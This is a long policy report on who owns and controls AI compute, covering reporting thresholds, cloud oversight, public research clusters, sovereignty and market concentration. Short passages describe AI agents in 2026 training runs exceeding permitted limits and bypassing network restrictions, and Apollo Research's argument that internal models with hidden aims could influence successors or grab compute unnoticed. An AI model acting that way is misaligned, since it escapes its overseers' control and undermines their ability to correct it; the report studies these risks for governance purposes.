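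Meta trained a model that exceeds the EU threshold on a cluster that would not have been reportable under the US order. At the speed Meta achieved, the cluster's 24,576 chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in 12 days and 10²⁶ in just under four months. A developer with enough time could therefore pass any of the model thresholds without using a reportable cluster.

A cluster can also be large enough to report without producing a new frontier model. Meta's 129,000 chips would have been such a cluster if the company had used them only to choose advertisements or to run a finished model for customers. A report on the size of Colossus 1 would have looked the same before and after the site switched from training to mainly inference.

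Cluster reports can reach the government before a training run starts, but they cover many machines that will never train a frontier model. Rules for developers identify the model and the company responsible for it, but the government may learn about them only once training is under way. The Commerce Department proposed collecting reports on both clusters and training runs six months ahead.

### Cloud companies as intermediaries

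*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators work through the companies that rent out compute, much as they already use banks to detect money laundering. Cloud providers would secure their customers' models against theft, keep records of who was using large amounts of compute, verify some of what customers told regulators, and enforce the rules by refusing or ending service.

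Suppose a lab rents 20,000 chips and tells the government that it will use them only for inference. The cloud company can multiply the chip-hours it bills by the chips' likely speed to get an upper limit on the computation used for training, and power use and network traffic would probably reveal a large training run. If the lab's account doesn't match this evidence, the company can ask for an explanation, alert the regulator or stop the job.

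Regulators have only a few large cloud companies to supervise, and those companies already collect much of this information for billing. But a customer could split its work between providers so that no provider saw a large run, or move it to a country with no such rule. A cloud company might also prefer not to report a customer worth billions of dollars a year, or might learn more than it should about a developer it competes with.

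A larger gap is that the proposal relies on the cloud provider and its customer being different companies. Google can report on Anthropic, which rents its TPUs, but when Google DeepMind trains Gemini, Google would be reporting on itself. Epoch AI studied five developers, and its median estimates put the compute they used at the end of 2025 at 6.1 million H100 equivalents. OpenAI, Anthropic and the small share that Meta rented made up about 3.0 million of that. A rule for cloud companies would therefore have covered only about half of the compute, and most of the rest belonged to the companies using it.

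#### Reaching a company that owns its cluster

Self-reporting is the simplest way to cover the other half. It depends on the company's honesty, but a false report about a large cluster would be risky. Outsiders can get some idea of what a company has built from satellite images, power connections and chip sales, although these show little about what it is training. Employees know more, which is one reason SB 53's whistleblower protections matter.

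Regulators could also demand good records from a company's infrastructure organisation. Meta's software already counts each training job against a team's budget, so its infrastructure organisation has much the same information about its frontier team that Amazon has about Anthropic. But unlike Amazon and Anthropic, the two groups at Meta have the same chief executive, who could overrule anyone who wanted to report a problem.

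The June draft would have given outside auditors full access, but their visits would have been six months apart. A training run as long as Llama 3's could start and finish between visits, and an auditor could then reconstruct it from the records but not stop it.

Embedded evaluators would work inside the company and could watch a training run as it happened. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers admit such evaluators from independent organisations. Anthropic committed to doing so, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Both companies rent nearly all their compute, so the companies they rent from could already observe some of their training. Evaluators would add more at Google, Meta or SpaceX, where no outside operator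 sees the work. The commitments are also voluntary, so a developer can usually ask the evaluators to leave.

### Models that never leave the company

Many rules for developers take effect when a company releases a model, but a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Employees can use it to write code, run experiments and help train its successor. Anthropic's stock-market filing shows that most of its compute goes to research and development, so this is a significant use of the chips.

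SB 53 requires a large developer's published framework to explain how the company assesses risks before it uses a model extensively in-house, and how it handles the danger that a model will get around human oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public can't obtain these summaries under the state's public records law.

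The company still writes the assessment, and the state receives only a summary of it. The duty also applies only to companies that have earned $500 million, so a well-funded lab that sold nothing could train a model on 100,000 chips and use it internally without having to send any summaries.

#### The dispute over the EU Act

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to those who place a model on the EU market. A recital, one of the explanatory passages that guide how courts read the law, excludes a model used only for internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and people's rights aren't affected. The Act also exempts research and development on a model before it reaches the market. On a narrow reading, a developer could use a powerful model inside the company indefinitely without taking on any of these duties.

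Those who read the Act more broadly point to the word "essential". If a model writes most of the code for a product that the company sells, or generates the training data for another model that it releases, it may well be essential to providing that product or model. They also argue that the two-week deadline for notifying the Commission, which can start as soon as the developer knows it will cross the threshold, makes little sense if the Act does not apply before release. The code of practice that the Commission endorsed in 2025 also calls for developers to manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development.

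The broad reading is stronger for a model that the company will eventually sell in Europe, because the developer then clearly has duties and the question is when they begin. It is weaker for a model that stays on servers in the United States and is used only for research, because the recital seems to exempt such a model unless its work is closely tied to a product.

#### Apollo Research's argument

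Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation unrelated to the investment firm Apollo, argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that the most serious risks may first appear when AI companies use their own models internally. A company's newest model is usually its most capable, and staff may use it with fewer safeguards than customers would get. If the model does much of the company's AI research, it could influence the training of its successors. A model with hidden aims might then pass them on, or gain access to more compute, before anyone noticed.

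Apollo Research also warned in the paper that a company automating its research could gain power by pulling far ahead of everyone else without releasing anything, and that governments and competitors would have little evidence that it had happened. It recommended that companies decide in advance who may use an internal model and for what, monitor the model for deceptive behaviour, and share key facts with selected outsiders, including governments. It also suggested that companies and governments plan jointly for emergencies.

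Much of this was speculative in 2025, and tighter internal controls can make it harder to find a model's faults. Researchers need early access to the model to find them, and a company that has to document every internal use will do less testing. But US legislators have begun to take up the same concern. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit requirements when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

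### Who stopped the runs in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training in summer 2026 after AI agents they were training or testing exceeded their permitted limits and reached outside systems. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

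OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent got around network restrictions during a training run. It ended that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

By these accounts, the developers stopped the runs by cancelling or postponing their own jobs, even though they rented nearly all the chips involved. They also decided which training was risky enough to pause and when to resume.

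The developers' landlords could have cut the power or blocked access, but they were badly placed to decide whether to do so. A cloud company can tell that a large training run is under way, but not that an agent in it has started to misbehave. A mistaken shutdown could be a costly breach of contract, and giving proper notice would take far too long. The landlords also had little financial reason to act, because developers usually owe rent whether or not they are training.

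Governments had even less power. SB 53 requires reports and allows fines, but doesn't let California order a company to stop training. The European Commission can have a model withdrawn from the EU market, but that does little to stop a training run in an American data centre before the model is released. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for the US government to have the authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to Lau and colleagues. Even that authority would cover only the release of a model, not its training. Governments may still have influenced the pauses indirectly, since both companies had reason to fear stricter laws if they carried on.

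It is hard for outsiders to check whether a developer has kept to a pause it declared for itself. A separate company that operates the cluster could help, even if it did not stop the run itself. Microsoft or Oracle could use power use and network traffic to check whether OpenAI's chips were still training a model together, although some permitted work might look similar. Prometheus has no outside operator, so if Meta announced a pause there, the public would have to rely on Meta's word unless an auditor or evaluator already had access.

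## Access for universities and public bodies

Most academics who study frontier AI have no control over the clusters that train it. They can ask a company for access, use models that companies have released, or apply for time on a public machine. The access they get determines which questions they can study and how fast they can work.

### What an outsider can get from a private cluster

Suppose a university group wants to know whether leaving chemistry papers out of a model's training data would stop it from giving dangerous advice. Through an online interface, the group can test the finished model's answers but can't trace them to particular training data. If the developer has published the model's parameters, the group can also run the model on its own chips, inspect the model's internal calculations and train it further. But to answer its question, the group needs control of training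 from the start, because it has to train two models whose data differ only in the chemistry papers.

| Route | What the outsider controls | Research it suits | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface to a finished model | The questions, and sometimes limited fine-tuning | Testing behaviour, using AI in other sciences | The company can change or withdraw the model |
| Cloud time at market price | The whole job, including the training data | Anything the budget covers, including pretraining | Price, and whether chips are available |
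| Donated credits | The same, within the donor's terms | Fine-tuning, evaluation, small training runs | A fixed amount that the donor need not renew |
| Joint project | Whatever the partners agree | Work on unreleased models or large clusters | The company has to want the answer |
| Employment at the company | Jobs within the team's quota | In principle everything, including frontier pretraining | The company sets priorities and decides what to publish |

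Even employees may not get the compute they need, as OpenAI's Superalignment team found.

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) gives an example of what happens when few groups can afford pretraining. Researchers initially credited much of the success of CLIP, a model that links images and text, to the mathematical objective used to train it. It took three years for controlled experiments to show that they had overestimated the objective's contribution.

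### How wide the gap is

The term "compute divide" dates back at least to Ahmed and Wahed's *The De-democratization of AI* (2020). They studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large technology firms and the top 50 universities had increased their presence at major AI conferences since 2012. They attributed the growing gap between large firms and other universities to unequal access to compute.

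The most frequently quoted figures, now historical, come from *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024), which examined 650 notable models and picked out those in the top quarter for training compute among models of their time. Academic labs produced about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, industry-only teams produced 81%. The paper also compared the hardware reported in 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference. On average, teams with industry members used hardware five times as powerful as other teams did, and around 30% of industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academic team.

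*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) reports that 15 of the natural language processing (NLP) researchers surveyed had access to 85.6% of the roughly 11,200 GPUs reported, while 87.8% of participants shared 9.7% of them. More than half of participants had been unable to run some experiments because they lacked compute.

Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 41% said their institution's cluster could not run a job across several servers. The sample was small and recruited through social media and word of mouth, but *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, November 2026) uses the survey as its evidence on academic hardware. The paper also cites figures showing that industry produced nearly 90%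 of notable AI models in 2024 and that Epoch AI found none from academia.

Newer studies of published papers make the gap look smaller. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, collected 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models from eight conferences between 2022 and 2024, and surveyed 229 first authors. Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, with no significant difference between academia and industry. Papers on pretraining used significantly more GPUs than others. However, only about one paper in six stated how many GPUs it used. Among the 140 papers whose numbers could be checked against the authors' accounts, 46% had used more than they reported.

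*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13,921 papers from three NLP conferences. Among papers that gave enough detail, median computing power rose from 91 teraFLOP/s in 2020 to 1,248 in 2025, the equivalent of four A100 GPUs. Meta's Llama 3 training run used up to 13,000 times the 2025 median. From 2020 to 2023, the best-equipped fifth of papers had 84% to 90% of the reported computing power but only 27% to 32% of the citations. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentile points in a paper's citation ranking.

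These results are consistent with the earlier ones because Besiroglu and colleagues counted the largest models, while most conference papers, including those from companies, describe modest experiments. Citations also can't measure the value of research that nobody could afford to do. Academics can evidently write influential papers with four GPUs, but those papers are mostly about models that someone else trained. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute only one to academia alone.

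### Who owns, runs and allocates the public machines

Companies hold most of the known cluster capacity, but governments have several programmes to give researchers a share of their own. Their status in early December 2026 was as follows:

| Programme | Who owns the machines | Who runs them | Who allocates time | Size and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | Federal agencies, universities and companies | Each provider | Reviewers, within each provider's rules | No single chip count; moving from pilot to permanent service |
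| Isambard-AI, UK | The public sector | University of Bristol | UK government and its research funder | About 5,400 Nvidia GH200s; fully open since July 2025 |
| EU AI factories | Mostly EuroHPC, an EU body, and host countries | National computing centres | EuroHPC and host countries | 19 in the network |
| EU AI gigafactories | Consortia led by industry | The consortia | EuroHPC and member states, for the time they buy | Up to seven; bids closed in November |
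| CalCompute, California | The state, if it follows its agency's advice | Undecided | Undecided | No chips yet |

#### The US: a catalogue of other people's machines

NAIRR is mainly a shared system for applying for time on many clusters. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the pilot in January 2024, and more than 25 private-sector partners contribute alongside federal agencies. According to Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, researchers at US institutions can apply, as can small businesses with federal grants. Reviewers decide each month on requests received by the 15th, and projects last twelve months. According to Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025), a full request needs a three-page proposal, and a small start-up request takes about two weeks. The same guide describes "Deep Partnerships", in which a company collaborates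 closely on selected projects.

Even a large donation of computing time can provide little to each recipient. According to NSF, the cloud company Voltage Park pledged a million H100-hours. That would keep 114 chips busy for a year. Allen and Taufer report that the pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. If they had shared Voltage Park's donation equally, each could have used four H100s for less than twelve days.

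In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million for a centre to run NAIRR, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a summary of the funding call, says the award can't pay for infrastructure. NSF also plans up to ten regional hubs under a $100 million programme, but it will mainly fund coordination and training, and expects states, universities, companies and philanthropists to contribute the computing. Senators reintroduced a bill this year to establish NAIRR permanently in law, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*.

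Even with a common application process, the most research-intensive US universities accounted for about 71% of users and three-quarters of the computing time on national academic systems between 2014 and 2023, according to Allen and Taufer. Smaller institutions often lack the staff to write proposals and help researchers use the machines.

#### Europe: from owning clusters to buying time

The EU's AI factories are built around publicly owned supercomputers. But consortia of companies, investors and public bodies will build the gigafactories, and EuroHPC and member states will then jointly buy time on them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. The EU expects up to €10 billion of public money to attract at least €20 billion of private investment. The intended users include universities, public authorities, start-ups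 and industry, according to *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories* (Avcioglu, 2026).

Most of the public money is conditional. The EU can give up to four projects €100 million each in a first phase and €400 million each in a second, and it can give up to three larger projects twice those amounts. That adds up to €5 billion, which member states are to match. But the first phase comes to only €1 billion, and *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) describes that amount as committed so far.

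ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that even the smaller projects must start with at least as many advanced chips as Europe's most powerful AI factory has now, then triple that number. The larger ones must eventually have at least four times as many as that factory has now. If the benchmark is Germany's JUPITER, which has about 24,000 GH200s, a large gigafactory would need about 96,000 chips. That is fewer than the 129,000 that Meta put into its five emptied data centres, though the gigafactory's chips could each be much faster. The EU expects to choose the winners by early 2027, and they will have up to 18 months after signing to start operating.

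#### California: a plan without a budget

SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, also called for a framework for CalCompute, a public computing resource. The state left the project out of its budget this May, so an independent group formed the planning consortium with the approval of the Government Operations Agency, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026). The consortium's report, due by 1 January, will describe what computing resources California already has and who lacks them.

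On 16 November the agency recommended that CalCompute be publicly owned and operated, so that independent researchers could test advanced AI systems. It proposed funding this with a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to independent verification organisations. California has not yet adopted the plan.

### Could Isambard-AI train Llama 3?

Isambard-AI's GH200 combines an ordinary processor with a GPU of the same generation as the H100, so a rough comparison with Meta's cluster is possible. The estimate below assumes that one job gets the whole machine, that each chip delivers the 400 teraFLOP/s Meta achieved, and that the model needs the same 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP:

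3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ (5,400 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 17.6 million seconds, or 204 days

| | Isambard-AI | Meta's Llama 3 cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 5,400 | 16,384 |
| Operations per second in practice | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Days without interruptions | 204 | 67 |
| Days with interruptions | About 211 | Up to 75 |

The last row is based on the assumptions that Isambard's chips fail as often as Meta's did, which means an interruption about every eight and a half hours, and that each interruption wastes 17 minutes, the longest time consistent with Meta's figures. Bristol might not match Meta's speed, which depended on a large engineering team as well as the hardware.

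Isambard-AI could probably train a model of that size in about seven months if the UK shut out every other user. With a tenth of the machine, the same project would take more than five and a half years. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold for frontier developers, would take the whole machine about a year and a half.

In the 204 days it would need to train one Llama 3, Isambard-AI could instead train about 34,000 models the size of Pythia-1B, which has a billion parameters. Khandelwal and colleagues calculate that eight H100s can train Pythia-1B in four days. Isambard-AI could run 675 such jobs at once. For questions about how training data or methods affect a model, thousands of controlled comparisons may well be more useful than a single large model that is already two years old. But researchers can't use small models to study abilities that appear only in large ones.

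### Owning a cluster or buying time

Owning chips is cheaper than renting them if they are in use most of the time. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a server with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to own, compared with about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. If a university could rent the server only when needed, at the same hourly rate, renting would therefore be cheaper below about 31% use. That threshold would be higher if the $200,000 excludes electricity and staff. Meta's research clusters were more than 80% occupied, and a well-run public cluster with a queue of applicants should reach a similar level.

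Public ownership also lets a government decide whose work gets priority. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend reserving public compute for research that companies are likely to neglect, such as independent scrutiny of large models, safety, and open models for neglected tropical diseases or under-resourced languages. A publicly owned cluster is particularly useful for testing frontier models, because the main cloud companies develop such models themselves or invest in companies that do. An evaluator that rents from them has to trust them not to monitor its work too closely or end its access.

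Renting chips is better than buying them for a short, large experiment. A group that needs 2,000 H100s for three weeks would use about a million chip-hours. At $3 per chip-hour, roughly the estimated price of Anthropic's first deal for Colossus, that would cost about $3 million, though a small customer would probably pay more. Buying the chips would cost about $60 million, based on the price of $30,000 each that Khandelwal and colleagues give. A group that rents could also start as soon as a provider had room, without constructing a building or hiring people to run it. A government that rents could switch to newer chips when its contract ended.

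Donated credits are a cheaper version of the same thing, but replacing public allocations with them may change the science a programme supports. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) finds that the two are associated with different kinds of AI work. It also finds that industry co-authors are associated with more ambitious work on AI models, even after accounting for funding, credits and compute. The study suggests that these co-authors may bring engineering experience, though companies may simply choose to join more ambitious projects. If experience is the reason, a public cluster with its own engineers could provide some of the expertise academics lack, but a voucher for cloud time would not.

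Universities that only want to run finished models face a different choice. CalMatters' *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026) reports that California State University has contracts with OpenAI worth roughly $56 million through 2029, while the state's community colleges are asking for $21 million next year to develop a more independent network. The colleges say this network would cost a fraction of what commercial services do. The two sums aren't directly comparable because they cover different users and models.

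### Dependence on the same suppliers

Critics of public programmes point out that governments still have to buy from the companies whose influence they hope to reduce. Isambard-AI's chips come from Nvidia. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with the American chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the gigafactories. It hopes that demand from the gigafactories will eventually support European processors, but the first gigafactories will have to use chips that are on sale now.

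Public buyers also compete for chips and cloud time with far richer customers. Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official, said the agency would be "priced out" of the most powerful systems, according to FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda*. She wants researchers to have broad access to the level below, because "you have to be in shooting distance" for a promising idea to reach the largest scale. Isambard-AI has about 0.3% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

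The objection is stronger against plans for technological independence than against plans to give researchers more control. If Nvidia stopped selling to the UK, Bristol could keep using the chips it has until they wore out, although repairs and software updates might become a problem. A university that rented the same chips could lose them when its contract ended. Ownership therefore gives a public body several years of secure use and the right to decide who gets time on the machine, but that body must still buy its next machine from the same few suppliers.

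Public clusters depend on AI developers for models too. California's colleges plan to run models released by companies, such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma or China's DeepSeek. Hao and colleagues found that researchers used Llama most. A developer can't easily take back a model that others have downloaded, but it can stop releasing new ones. Researchers would then need a cluster big enough to train a replacement, and today's public clusters could train only models well behind the frontier.

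## What ownership figures can and cannot show in policy arguments

A few companies own most of the world's AI chips, and analysts cite that fact in arguments about regulation, national power, competition and which lab will lead. Many of the figures come from Epoch AI, which assigns chips to owners without strict legal or financial criteria and advises against using the results to value a company's assets. Analysts who argue from these figures must also assume something about what owners can do with their chips, and that assumption is often wrong.

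### Compute as a point of regulation

Sastry, Heim and colleagues make a detailed case for regulating AI through its hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They start from the premise that frontier models need enormous amounts of compute. They then give four properties that make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled people:

- Compute is detectable, because a large cluster needs thousands of specialised chips, a big building and tens of megawatts of power.
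- It is excludable. Whoever has the chips can keep others off them, and two users can't use the same computing power at once. Anyone can copy a published algorithm.
- It is quantifiable, since a regulator can count chips and look up their speeds.
- Its supply chain is concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan makes most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" concludes that governments could use compute to see who is developing AI, steer resources towards beneficial work and enforce rules. It also argues that regulating only the use of finished models would not be enough. One copy of a model runs on relatively few chips, so regulators would struggle to find every copy, especially if someone had stolen or published the model.

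Ownership figures seem to strengthen this case because they help a regulator find large clusters, but they don't show what runs on them. If five hyperscalers own 71% of the world's AI compute, a regulator can start with those five companies. Sastry and colleagues write that the location and ownership of chips "can only tell a regulator so much about the usage of that compute", and they suggest that cloud companies report large-scale use as well. The owner may also not know how the chips are used. Valor, the fund that leased chips to xAI, could have given a regulator an inventory and a lease, but probably no record of what xAI was training.

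The concentrated supply chain gives governments power over new chips, but not over those already installed. Power over new chips matters a lot when the market is growing this fast. If the world's stock triples every year, as it did in 2025, two-thirds of all chips are less than a year old. A buyer that could get no new chips would keep the ones it had, but its share of the world total would fall by two-thirds within a year.

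Sastry and colleagues also explore ways to bypass the owner. A chip could carry a digital licence that the regulator renews periodically, and slow down or stop working if the licence expired. Chips could be designed not to link up in groups above an approved size. For the riskiest training runs, several parties might have to approve the job cryptographically before the chips would start, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. They treat these as options for extreme risks, partly because an attacker who took over the controls could disable computing infrastructure.

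#### Hooker's critique of thresholds

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) disputes the link between compute and risk. She argues that no government has justified choosing a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations over any other number, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. She also points out that small models now often outperform much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters easily beat Falcon with 180 billion, and Aya 23, also with 8 billion, beat BLOOM, which had 22 times as many.

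These examples compare parameter counts, not training compute. A small model trained on a lot of text can take as many operations to train as a large one trained on little. A high score on a general leaderboard also doesn't measure danger. But Hooker gives other evidence that compute is a loose guide, including gains from better data and from techniques applied after the main training phase. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pretraining. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one to get similar abilities with far less compute.

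A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. When Hooker wrote, no model in public use met the US threshold of 10²⁶ operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that by the end of 2028 about 81 models will exceed it, and 165 will exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one adjusted each year to the models released, and combine compute with measures of performance.

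Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) as a first filter that picks out models for closer inspection, to be used alongside other tools such as capability tests. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) ties the harm from a badly placed threshold to what happens to a developer that crosses it. If the developer only has to register its model, a bad threshold creates unnecessary paperwork for some companies. It does much more harm if the government restricts how the model can be released. Heim and Koessler's argument therefore answers Hooker well when developers only have to report, but it is weak when the threshold alone would decide what they may do.

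#### Better algorithms and scattered training

Sastry and colleagues accept that algorithmic progress will erode compute governance, because developers need fewer operations each year to reach a given level of ability. If that requirement fell by two-thirds a year, a job that needed 16,384 chips, as Meta's Llama 3 run did, would need about 600 of the same chips three years later. Isambard-AI, the UK's public cluster, could run eight such jobs at once.

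The companies with the biggest clusters also benefit from better algorithms, so figures for large fleets still help identify who could train the most capable model at any given time. The figures are much less useful if the danger begins at a fixed level of capability, because the number of organisations that can reach that level grows every year, and most of the newcomers will be too small to be named in a table of owners.

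A developer can often get better answers from a finished model by using more compute when it runs (inference), so a model trained below a threshold might come to match one trained above it, according to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). However, a model at the level of GPT-4 might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times as much inference compute. A threshold that counted inference would have to depend on how people used the model. But anyone who wants thousands of times the usual compute for each answer has to own or rent the chips, so this trend weakens training thresholds more than it weakens the case for monitoring large fleets of chips.

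Distributed training would make large runs harder to detect, because a developer could split one run among several smaller data centres. If one company owns all the sites, ownership figures show their combined capacity better than a count of individual data centres does. Meta's five converted buildings might each have fallen outside a rule for single sites, but Meta's total includes them all.

A training run split across several owners' clusters would be harder to detect. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* points out that proposals to make data centres check their customers' identities also rely on compute thresholds, as California's vetoed SB 1047 did. If a customer divided a run of 10²⁶ operations equally among five providers, each would handle 2 × 10²⁵, and none would have to check. Slow links between providers would make this difficult for a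 frontier run today.

### National power

Analysts often treat the compute a country's companies own as a measure of national strength, because frontier AI needs compute and they expect AI to contribute to economic and military power. They usually compare the United States and China. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the leading US hyperscalers, and that their share had been falling.

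Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese companies own 5% of the world's AI compute, or about 1 million of 20 million H100e, leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI later estimated that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips were smuggled into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. Including them would raise the share to between 6.5% and 13%. Even at 13%, China would be far behind the US hyperscalers, as Epoch AI expected when it published the 5% estimate. But Chinese companies would have more than twice as much compute as the ownership figure suggests.

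The figure also leaves out compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. If a company in Shenzhen rents chips in Malaysia, the chips count towards the Malaysian or American firm that owns them. Every 200,000 H100e rented this way would add one percentage point to China's share of compute used without changing its share of compute owned. The November 2026 US rule on remote access should limit such rentals, but it exempts small amounts and recommender systems.

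Some of the compute China owns may be less powerful than it appears. According to Epoch AI, Huawei overtook Nvidia last year as the country's main source of AI computing power, but that ranking is based on rated speed, which may not match performance in practice.

A small share of the world's compute can still be a large amount. The million H100e that many Chinese companies divide among themselves is about as much as Meta's frontier lab used at the end of 2025. A cluster as large as Meta's 129,000 H100s would take up only 13% of it. The shortage probably limits how many experiments Chinese developers can run and how many customers they can serve more than it limits any one developer's ability to train a large model. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that open models such as DeepSeek's were not too far behind the leaders in quality.

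#### Location, operator and chip supplier

Governments that don't want to depend on foreign compute talk about "compute sovereignty". *人工智能计算主权*, a Chinese reposting of a 2025 paper by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, divides the idea into three questions: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supplied the chips. The study covers nine large public cloud providers with about 70% of the world market. Most of them both own and run their clouds, so the question of who owns the data centres largely covers who operates them too.

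The number of countries that count as having sovereign AI computing varies widely with the definition of sovereignty. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that researchers found 132 cloud regions (groups of large, connected data centres) with AI chips, in 33 countries. Nine of the countries had only chips suited to inference. Brazil was the only country in South America with any AI regions, and South Africa the only one in Africa. If sovereignty also requires a domestic cloud company to run the data centres, only the United States, China and a few European countries qualify. If the test is who supplies the chips, most of these would depend on an American company, because most of the chips came from Nvidia.

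Counting regions can give a misleading picture of national strength. The United States had 26 of the 132 regions and China had 22, but the five US hyperscalers own about 14 times as much AI compute as all Chinese companies together. A region counts once whether it has a hundred chips or a hundred thousand, and the method misses private clusters such as Meta's. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* counts the regions of nine providers in the same way and records which types of chip each region offers. This makes it useful for finding where a customer can rent a given chip, but not for comparing total capacity.

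Foreign operators run many of the data centres that governments think of as their own. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth about $360 billion in total. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which made up 48% of the total value. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American shares were 27% of projects and 56% of value. Chinese companies operated 8% of all projects, which made up 5% of the value, though the researchers think these figures are too low because China publishes little.

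A government can claim authority over a data centre mainly because it is on the country's territory or because one of the country's companies runs it. Epoch AI's import data suggest that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and 10% is in China. If American companies run 48% of the remaining 18%, the US government could claim authority over roughly 81% of the total. That share falls to about 71% using the estimate, cited by Richardson and colleagues, that 54% is on US soil.

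Both results are rough. The researchers used investment as a stand-in for compute, stopped collecting data in 2024 and found no operator for projects that made up 36% of the value. A legal claim is also weaker than control. If the US government ordered an American company to cut off a customer in Malaysia, the company might have to break Malaysian law to obey, and the staff and machines would be in Malaysia.

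The right test of sovereignty depends on what a government fears. If it fears losing service in a crisis, it should want the machines on its own territory, where it can protect or even seize them. Hawkins and colleagues note that attracting data centres can make supply more secure, but that the host country must then provide the energy, water and land. If it fears that a foreign government will obtain data or cut off customers, the operator's nationality matters more. The chip supplier's nationality matters most for repairs and the next purchase.

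Few countries can satisfy all three tests. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that a state may seek sovereignty in some parts of the AI supply chain while depending on foreign companies for others, and that countries behind the frontier may care more about adopting AI quickly. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country maps what it depends on, diversifies its suppliers and insists on technical standards that make switching easier. Foreign suppliers, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, sell products to meet the demand for sovereignty, according to Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*.

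### Market concentration

Ownership figures also support a worry about competition. Developers need compute to build frontier models, a few companies own most of it, and several of those companies have AI labs of their own. These companies could refuse to supply a rival or charge it too much. According to Epoch AI, the five hyperscalers' share has risen from 63% in early 2024 to 71%, which adds to the worry.

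So far, two of the leading developers have succeeded while owning few chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, yet they were first and third in compute used at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimates. Owning many chips has not guaranteed success either. Microsoft and Amazon have huge fleets, but Epoch AI considers their internal labs much less advanced than Google's and Meta's.

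OpenAI and Anthropic have reached the frontier on rented chips, but they have unusual bargaining power. They have raised enormous sums, partly from the cloud companies themselves, and a supplier that turned one of them away would lose billions of dollars a year. A new developer with $50 million lacks that power, so the two companies' success does not show that it could also reach the frontier by renting.

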